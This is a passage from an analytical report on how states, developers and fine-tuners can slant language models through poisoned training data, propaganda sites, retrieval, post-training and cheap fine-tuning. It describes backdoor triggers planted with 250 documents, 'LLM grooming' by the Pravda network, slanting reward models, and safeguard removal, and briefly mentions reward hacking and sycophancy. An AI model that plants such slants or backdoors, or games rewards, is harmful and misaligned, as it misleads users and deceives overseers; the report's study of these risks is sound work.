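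For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of 0.2%, compared with 1.64% in Waight and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copied wording found elsewhere. If only the matches on known government or news sites count, Waight and colleagues' figure also drops to about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and the lists of sites differ, but it suggests that Li and colleagues' figures for other languages may also miss a lot of copied text.

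### What 250 documents can do

Governments publish millions of pages, but an attacker with a narrower aim may need very few. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tried to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish when a prompt contains it. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data.

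The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack. If the number of documents needed stays the same, larger models are easier targets, because a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant them.

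Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could put any message into a chatbot, though news reports sometimes cite the result as if they had. A trigger phrase is presumably easy to teach because nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, whereas a claim about Taiwan has to compete with everything else people have written about Taiwan. A propagandist also wants to reach people who would not know to type the trigger phrase.

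Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive post-training. More training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a change of opinion. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of material praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the models preferred the praised company up to about 20 percentage points more often than models trained on clean text. After ordinary post-training, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the shift produced by the largest amount of planted text. Graf and colleagues also estimate that most text planted by outsiders would never reach a corpus,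 because crawlers miss it or filters discard it.

In Waight and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the slant remained after post-training. Language may explain the difference. Their model learned the slant in Chinese but went through post-training in English, which may have left much of what it had learned in Chinese unchanged. If so, it would be easier to slant a model's answers in Uyghur or Turkmen than in English. Graf and colleagues also expect languages with less text to be more exposed.

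### When the chatbot searches for state media

Li and colleagues also used the 118 million articles to test what happens when a model reads state media just before it answers. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Their software found the articles closest to each question and gave them to one of four models, which then had to say which country the territory belonged to.

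The models' answers shifted towards a country's claims when the question was in that country's language and came with only its state media articles. English articles, which many governments publish for foreign readers, made the answers differ more between languages than domestic articles did. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the English articles were more slanted or the models gave English more weight. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

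They also checked the answers against Wikipedia. State media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. Searching Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, unsurprisingly, since Wikipedia was also the reference for this check.

All four models date from 2024, and the software gave them only text from state media. An ordinary chatbot searches the whole web, so the danger depends on how often users ask about something that only state media have covered.

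### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known case of a suspected attempt to reach chatbots. It is a group of websites, unrelated to the newspaper, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at about 150. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures that Bergmanis and colleagues cite. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably publishing for machines, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

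A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had worded some of them to get round the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn against it. They tested four chatbots with 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

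Almost all of those citations came in reply to narrow questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that successful grooming would show up across many kinds of question.

This is a good argument against the idea that the network has made models pro-Russian in general, but a weaker one against the idea that the network is useful to Russia. Anyone who publishes millions of articles a year will be the only source on many minor subjects, and filling such gaps may be how the tactic works. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially.

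Later tests suggest the result depends heavily on the questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news did not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, and Mistral in 48%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

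Other tests found less evidence of influence. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that the German Pravda site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

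None of these tests compares a model trained on Pravda articles with one trained without them. They are good evidence that chatbots sometimes find Russian propaganda when they search, but they can't show that the network has changed any model's weights.

The number of people who see such answers is also uncertain. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for news by Ukraine's share of news searches, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers that show Russian influence. The audits disagree about that last share, so the total could easily be several times too high or too low.

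The evidence of intent is stronger. Baker and Bengani's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The firm planned Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots understand about politics. Головне в Україні's Ukrainian version of the report, *Російська вікі-війна намагається спотворити реальність, свідчать документи*, adds that a plan for Germany called for 200,000 web pages. Three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia appeared, but their hosting company blocked them, and the prime minister whom Russia had targeted with false stories won his election. Plans like these are weak evidence of results, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

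At least one government besides Russia's has tried this. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Gault (2026) reported that an Israeli-funded think tank was publishing AI-written essays so that chatbots would pick them up.

### Who can use this route

Governments that control their press have the best chance of influencing a model through its training data. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. These governments can also keep criticism out of every developer's corpus by stopping local journalists from publishing it, but they have much less control over text in a language that many people write abroad.

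Smaller groups can afford to publish too. Running a network of websites takes ordinary web skills and costs far less than training a frontier model, especially if the sites copy their articles or use AI to write them. These groups are more likely to influence a model when it searches the web for a subject so obscure that nobody else has written about it.

Someone who publishes text on the public web can't choose which models learn from it, make a chatbot refuse a question, or test the result before the developer releases the model. A company that trains its own model has far more control. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. The difference could come from any stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus.

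The delay depends on whether the text reaches the model through training or search. Text meant for training, like a change to a data filter, takes effect only after a developer's next pre-training run, whose timing the publisher doesn't control. Search is much faster. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on July 19, and Mistral was repeating the claim in August.

Developers can also respond faster to text that a chatbot finds by searching. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim hardly changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. Blocking sites before training, as Bergmanis and colleagues did with the Pravda network's domains, has the same weakness.

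## Post-training by the company that owns the model

A company that trains its own models already has the weights, chips and staff to change the models' answers, because it post-trains every model it sells.

### Training on written answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good answers, one token at a time, as in pre-training. People or another language model can write the examples. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, includes refusals among these examples. It also warns of "over-refusal", where a model declines legitimate requests such as medical questions, so a developer has to mix refusals with ordinary answers.

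Training a model to refuse another subject takes very little compute. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If each prompt and its refusal came to 500 tokens, 10,000 pairs would total 5 million tokens. By the training rule, one pass over them would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 37 billion active parameters, or roughly an hour on one H100 at 30% of peak throughput.

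This method requires someone to produce an example of the answer the company wants. For qualities such as tact or fairness, people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The company recruits raters, gives them guidelines for judging answers, and uses their judgments to train the model. Ball and Hackemann point out that the company could pick only raters who share its views and instruct them to judge answers by those views.

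The company then chooses prompts, has the model write two or more answers to each, and asks the raters which they prefer. The more prompts on a subject, the more the raters influence the model's answers about it. Managers may also drop raters who often disagree with the rest. This is a sensible check on careless work, but on political questions it would also remove dissenters.

These choices become training data for a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

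P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. If the raters disagree, training moves the scores toward the gap at which the predicted chance of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it. If 60% choose A, that gap is 0.405 in A's favor. The calculation is the same whether the raters preferred A for its clear prose or for its praise of the ruling party.

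The company can now train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With the score as its only guide, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. The software therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model:

objective = average of r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) ÷ p₀(answer))

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference copy assign to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

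Suppose the reference copy defends a tax cut in half of its answers and attacks it in the other half, and 60% of the raters prefer the defence. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a defence by about 58, so the trained model defends the tax cut 98% of the time. A company whose raters lean slightly towards one side could end up with a model that almost never takes the other. Real training stops short of the exact solution and reward models make mistakes, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

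The penalty can be very light. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, lists a β of 0.001 for one run on a 32-billion-parameter model. The team also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement.

Training a model too hard to raise its reward score can backfire. When DeepSeek trained a model against its reward model for helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, a problem called reward hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models may also learn to write at needless length or appeal to the raters' biases. A company that rewarded loyalty too heavily might end up with a model whose flattery was so crude that users noticed.

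Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearrange the exact solution to express the score in terms of the chatbot's and the reference model's probabilities, then use that expression in place of the score in the pairwise loss. DPO is simpler to run, but a slant in the comparisons still ends up in the chatbot.

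### Training from a written document

Other methods replace most of the raters with written principles or policies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace the raters' choices in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the company's written policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. Ball and Hackemann note that this method needs no human preferences for safety training.

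To change a value, an employee edits the written principle, has a model generate new training data and runs the training again. The principle "present both sides of disputed political questions" could become "present the government's position as settled", and the rest of the process would stay the same. With human feedback, the company would have to brief its raters again, collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model before retraining.

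| | Supervised fine-tuning | Human feedback | Written document |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Writers, or a model in their place | Raters and their managers | A few authors |
| Data | Example answers | Comparisons between answers | Prompts (a model produces the rest) |
| Skill | Standard training | Reinforcement learning, managing raters | Reinforcement learning, careful drafting |
| To change a value | Replace the examples | Collect new comparisons and retrain | Edit the text and retrain |

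A company that wanted to hide a model's loyalty to its owner could do so more easily by changing a document than by instructing raters, because only a few employees need to see the change, while raters who receive an odd instruction may talk about it. But an auditor can read a document much faster than tens of thousands of raters' comparisons, provided the company hands over the version it used.

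Reinforcement learning takes specialist staff whether the feedback comes from people or from a document. *Olmo 3* explains that the theory is not well developed, so its developers had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Technical problems took up at least a day of the roughly five-day final runs.

### How much computing post-training takes

The best-known figures, now dated, come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took 0.2% of the total and cost $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also used outputs from one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, so part of the work had already gone into that model.

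R1 itself needed far more, a reported 147,000 chip-hours costing $294,000. Of those hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning and no written examples, 5,000 to creating data for supervised fine-tuning, and 41,000 to the final R1. The $294,000 covered only post-training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the base model cost about $6 million on top of that.

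*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives a newer breakdown for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out long reasoning first.

| Model | Base model (chip-hours) | Post-training (chip-hours) | Post-training share | Post-training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,783,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,783,000 | 147,000 | 5% | $294,000 |
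| Olmo 3 Instruct | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% | $14,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 8% | $193,000 |

All costs assume $2 per chip-hour. Olmo 3's base figure includes a round of supervised fine-tuning that both versions share, so their true post-training shares are somewhat higher. The main pre-training run took about 1.05 million of the base hours, which means Think's share in this table can't exceed about 14%.

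Reinforcement learning accounts for almost all of the difference between the two Olmo versions. In this stage, Think trained on 18.7 billion tokens, with practice answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens each, while Instruct trained on 564 million tokens. At about 10 operations per parameter for each token, Think's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.6% of the pre-training compute, but Think's post-training used about 9% as many chip-hours as the main pre-training run.

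The gap arises because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. The chips that updated Think's weights were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to finish generating answers. Epoch AI accounts for this inefficiency in its cost estimates by assuming that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's peak, compared with 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. A regulator who counts only FLOP will therefore underestimate how much money and chip time a company spends on reinforcement learning.

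The table probably understates the compute used in post-training in other ways too. After the first release, the Olmo 3 team continued its best Think run for another 21 days on 224 chips. This took about 113,000 chip-hours, more than the whole Think figure in the table. In every post-training stage, over 91% of the chip-hours went to experiments and failed runs, compared with 68.5% for pre-training. When experiments and failed runs are included, reinforcement learning took 17% of the chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family. The team also spent 4.9 million hours on a less powerful kind of chip to generate and filter post-training data.

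Leading companies rarely publish such figures, but they may well devote a larger share of their compute to post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. A company that works this way can change its products substantially without a new pre-training run.

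### Whether "moderate–high" is right

Ball and Hackemann rate the computing resources for post-training "moderate–high". That rating fits reasoning models better than alignment controls, because most of the extra reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems with checkable answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) left out the data from this stage of Olmo 3 Instruct because it consists mainly of mathematics and code.

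A company that wants to change its chatbot's political answers can alter only the cheaper steps of post-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training cost about $10,000 in chip time, and the steps specific to Olmo 3 Instruct cost about $14,000, excluding the fine-tuning it shares with Olmo 3 Think. The same steps would cost more on a frontier model, but would still be a small part of its budget. "Low" would therefore be a fairer rating for a company that already has a working recipe. "Moderate" fits a company that also has to repeat the reasoning training, and "High" fits one that is inventing the method or running reinforcement learning on the scale of the largest developers.

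The same rating is easier to defend for technical expertise. Adding refusals is routine, but a company that changes a model's behaviour late in training has to check that it has not damaged the model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning also remains difficult to run. The company already employs people with much of this expertise, so an owner who orders a change needs little of it personally.

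Ball and Hackemann call post-training changes moderately easy to make. All post-training for the first Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, including several trial runs and evaluation. Renting the cluster for that time would cost about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A company could therefore respond to an official's demand within days or weeks.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

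Post-training can also make a model better at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared the participants' final opinions with those of a control group.

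The study tested two kinds of post-training. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect.

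On two open-weight Llama models, the reward model added an average of 2.3 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect of the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%.

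This is weaker evidence than it first appears that small models can match large ones. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A much larger model therefore chose every reply the small Llama gave, and OpenAI could have refused the fine-tuning job. Selecting replies didn't change Llama's weights, and the supervised fine-tuning that did change them made no clear difference. A developer could use the same reward model in reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give the more persuasive reply on its own, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this.

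Their comparison of two versions of GPT-4o is better evidence of what a large developer can do. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and the researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. They estimate that training a model with 100 times the compute of the largest current ones would add only 3.2 points. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower in the newer version. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, in which case a company that was trying might achieve more.

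The reward model made the Llama models slightly less accurate too, by 2.2 points. More persuasive conversations generally contained more factual claims, but false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. But the participants were paid, had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, and knew they were discussing politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled arguments. A company could still affect a lot of people if its chatbot tried similar persuasion in conversations they were already having, though the experiments don't show how large that effect would be.

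### Which stage a slant comes from

A finished model may lean one way politically because its developer trained it to or because it picked up the slant from its training data. Ceron and colleagues looked for political content in the training data of three open model families. They had language models label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and checked the labels against human judgements.

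About 5.4% of the pre-training documents were political, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents, but the post-training data was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training collections. For Olmo 3, the factor was 6.3 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.5 in the DPO data.

They then tested the models on 239 political statements from voter-advice websites, with 72 wordings of each statement and 30 answers to each wording. On eight policy issues, the Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished versions. For example, its answers favoured more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed tighter limits on migration. Post-training changed only the strength of these positions. Part of the apparent change may have occurred because post-training made the models better at answering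 the question, which base models often fail to do.

Across the eight issues, the models' positions closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show which stage is responsible, because the pre-training collections and the post-training data all lean the same way, so a model would match almost any of them. Stronger evidence on that question is that the slant was present before post-training began. But only Olmo 3 had data and models available for every stage, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim that the correlations show cause.

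Their results come from models whose developers don't appear to have been trying to produce a slant, so they are weak evidence of how far a determined company could go. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier attempts to make models less left-leaning through further training, which had modest success. One of the studies they cite found that changing a model's politics in one language also affected its answers in others. A company that retrains a model in English could therefore also change its answers in languages that nobody on the team reads.

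## Fine-tuning by people outside the developer

A company, a ministry or a hobbyist can fine-tune a model that somebody else pre-trained, using their own examples. How much control they get depends largely on whether they have the weights.

### With or without the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on whatever they like and publish the result, and nobody reviews their training examples. The licence may set conditions, but the developer often cannot tell who is breaking them.

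A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's hosted service has less freedom than someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, because the developer keeps the weights, can screen the training examples and can close the customer's account for breaking its terms of use. Screening probably catches weapons instructions more reliably than it catches propaganda, because slanted answers about history look much like other training data.

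Ball and Hackemann's table lists "model weights" as the access that post-training requires, but customers of a fine-tuning service need only an account. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service, so the table's entry is becoming more accurate for its models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

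Other companies host fine-tuning for open-weight models, such as Thinking Machines Lab, which runs a service called Tinker. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Customers write the training procedure, while the service's software schedules the chips and recovers from crashes, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. Sacra reports in *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* that customers can also download the tuned weights. Someone without chips can therefore have as much control as someone who did all the training in-house.

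### Low-rank adaptation

Tinker keeps its costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids retraining all of a model's weights. Most of these weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers, and conventional fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it. B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them gives a grid of the same size as W, which the software adds to it:

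new matrix = W + B × A

B and A hold 131,072 numbers each, so the fine-tuner trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, about 0.4% as many. The 16, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, because every row of B × A is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. A rank of 16 is often enough to change a model's tone or which questions it refuses. Teaching the model many new facts may take a higher rank or conventional training.

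Training small matrices instead of the model's own weights mainly saves memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight it adjusts, to store the weight, its gradient and some running averages. Adjusting every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. Weights that stay fixed need only 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total, which leaves plenty of room on one H100 for training the small matrices.

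LoRA cuts the computation needed for fine-tuning by only about a third. Training still has to run each token through all the original weights and pass the error back through them, which takes about 4 operations per parameter. LoRA skips the other 2 operations per parameter, which full fine-tuning uses to calculate a correction for each weight.

The fine-tuner can also share B and A by themselves, as a small file that anyone with the original model can add to it.

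### Current prices

Tinker raised its price for training Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). At the new price, the modest fine-tuning job in the earlier examples, which uses ten million tokens, would cost $4.40. By the training rule, a million tokens need only about 9 cents of H100 time at $2 an hour, so most of the price is for convenience. Huynh, who writes for a company that rents out computing power, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing for small models.

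Large models cost more, partly because their weights fill many chips. The highest price on Tinker's list earlier in 2026 was $12.81 per million tokens. At that rate the same ten million tokens would cost $128, or about $140 if the price has since risen by a tenth, as Qwen3-8B's did.

These prices don't include the work of preparing examples and checking the result, though language models can write the examples and AI agents can do a growing share of the training work.

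### Perplexity's R1 1776

In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political censorship, training it to answer questions that the original avoided. Perplexity released the result as R1 1776.

DeepSeek had restricted its R1 model in two places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive topics, and refusals and party-line answers that come from the weights. Running a separate copy of the model avoids the filters but not the trained behaviour. For example, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 ignored the financial question and recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, according to Ollama's download page for *r1-1776*, Perplexity's retrained version. Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning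 without first dealing with this behaviour, eWeek reported.

Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, according to *R1dacted* (2025). It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and language models to judge whether the answers were evasive or overly sanitised. In the notes published with *R1 1776*, the company reports that the retrained model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

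Perplexity could have done this training cheaply. If each prompt and answer came to 2,000 tokens, one pass over the data would cover 80 million tokens and cost about $1,000, even at Tinker's highest price. Perplexity may have spent much more on finding the topics, writing good answers and running trials. Still, a government that relies on post-training to censor an open-weight model should expect outsiders to be able to undo much of that censorship.

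Under Ball and Hackemann's definition, R1 1776 looks like the opposite of misuse because it restored access to information that a state had wanted withheld. Perplexity had a commercial motive, but it announced the change and let anyone download the model, so users could judge the result and choose a different model.

Perplexity's description of the model as "unbiased" is harder to accept. The company tested whether the model would answer, so a model that gave the US government's position on every question about Taiwan might have passed. It also chose topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, so the test provides little evidence about subjects on which an American company might have its own reasons to be careful. Someone else could follow the same steps with different answers to bias a model.

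### Adding a slant

Some of the clearest evidence that outsiders can slant a model comes from research. Waight and colleagues, working outside Meta, slanted Meta's Llama 2 by training it on 6,400 articles of scripted Chinese news. If the articles averaged 2,000 tokens each, training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100.

Earlier attempts to make models less left-leaning, cited by Ceron and colleagues, had only modest effects. Llama 2 may have been unusually easy to change because it had seen so little Chinese text. Reversing a model's position on a subject it has read about millions of times is probably harder than filling a gap in its knowledge or, as Perplexity did, training it to say things it already knows.

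Removing safeguards is a separate aim. It is cheap on open-weight models, and people share and sell ready-made altered copies, as Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The main danger is that users might harm other people with the model's help, whereas censorship and propaganda target the users themselves.

### Whether fine-tuners lack resources

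Fine-tuning takes few resources at these prices, and some fine-tuners have a great deal of money. Ball and Hackemann nevertheless leave fine-tuners out of their analysis, partly on the grounds that they have few resources.

Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a programming tool, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large collection of code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then used reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the original (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute to change the model as Moonshot used to make it. For the next version, Composer 2.5,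 Cursor's share of the compute rose to 85%, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor's revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion a year by November 2025 (Digital Applied, 2026).

Cursor used post-training to improve a coding assistant, but a company of its size could also post-train a model to spread a political message, for a tiny fraction of what it already spends.

Fine-tuners can also start from good models, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and further training can narrow the gap in a particular field. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A company's own benchmark may favor its product, but Composer 2.5 later came third on an independent index of coding agents,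 according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

The lag matters less for propaganda than for programming. A chatbot doesn't need to be the best available to give a slanted account of an election, and many users would not notice if it were a year behind. The lag matters more for attracting users, since people who have a choice tend to choose the better product.

### Whether fine-tuners lack reach

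Download counts partly support Ball and Hackemann's point about reach. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own machines, lists 405,500 in total. These are large numbers for a specialised model, but the leading chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches, because a downloaded copy may never be used, or a company may serve it to millions. Perplexity also offered R1 1776 on its own platform, and the download counts exclude those users. Other people can also fine-tune the released model further, and Hugging Face listed 11 such versions of R1 1776.

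A slanted model can reach many people if its owner already has an audience. A phone maker could install one on all its handsets, and an employer could make one the only chatbot its staff may use. Neither model would have to win users by being better than ChatGPT.

Governments can do the same in schools and public offices. Ball and Hackemann note that states usually cannot develop models directly but have computing power and can hire skilled people. They also cite reports of state intervention or attempts to build politically aligned models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. Such a government could start from an open-weight model and pay only for the changes, without persuading or coercing the original developer. It could also ban the alternatives. The paper treats states, developers and fine-tuners as separate groups, but a state that adapts an open-weight model has the reach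 of a state at the cost of fine-tuning.

Users may not know that a model was built on another developer's model. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, did know, and said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using the model through a hosted training platform under a commercial agreement. Someone who downloads public weights needs no such agreement, so even the original developer may not know who is adapting its model or why.

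### The European one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that developed it and put it on the market. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission explains when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider as well. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, a term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication of when this has happened, the Commission uses a threshold:

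compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute. A fixed limit would be easier to exceed when adapting a large model, even if the change were trivial.

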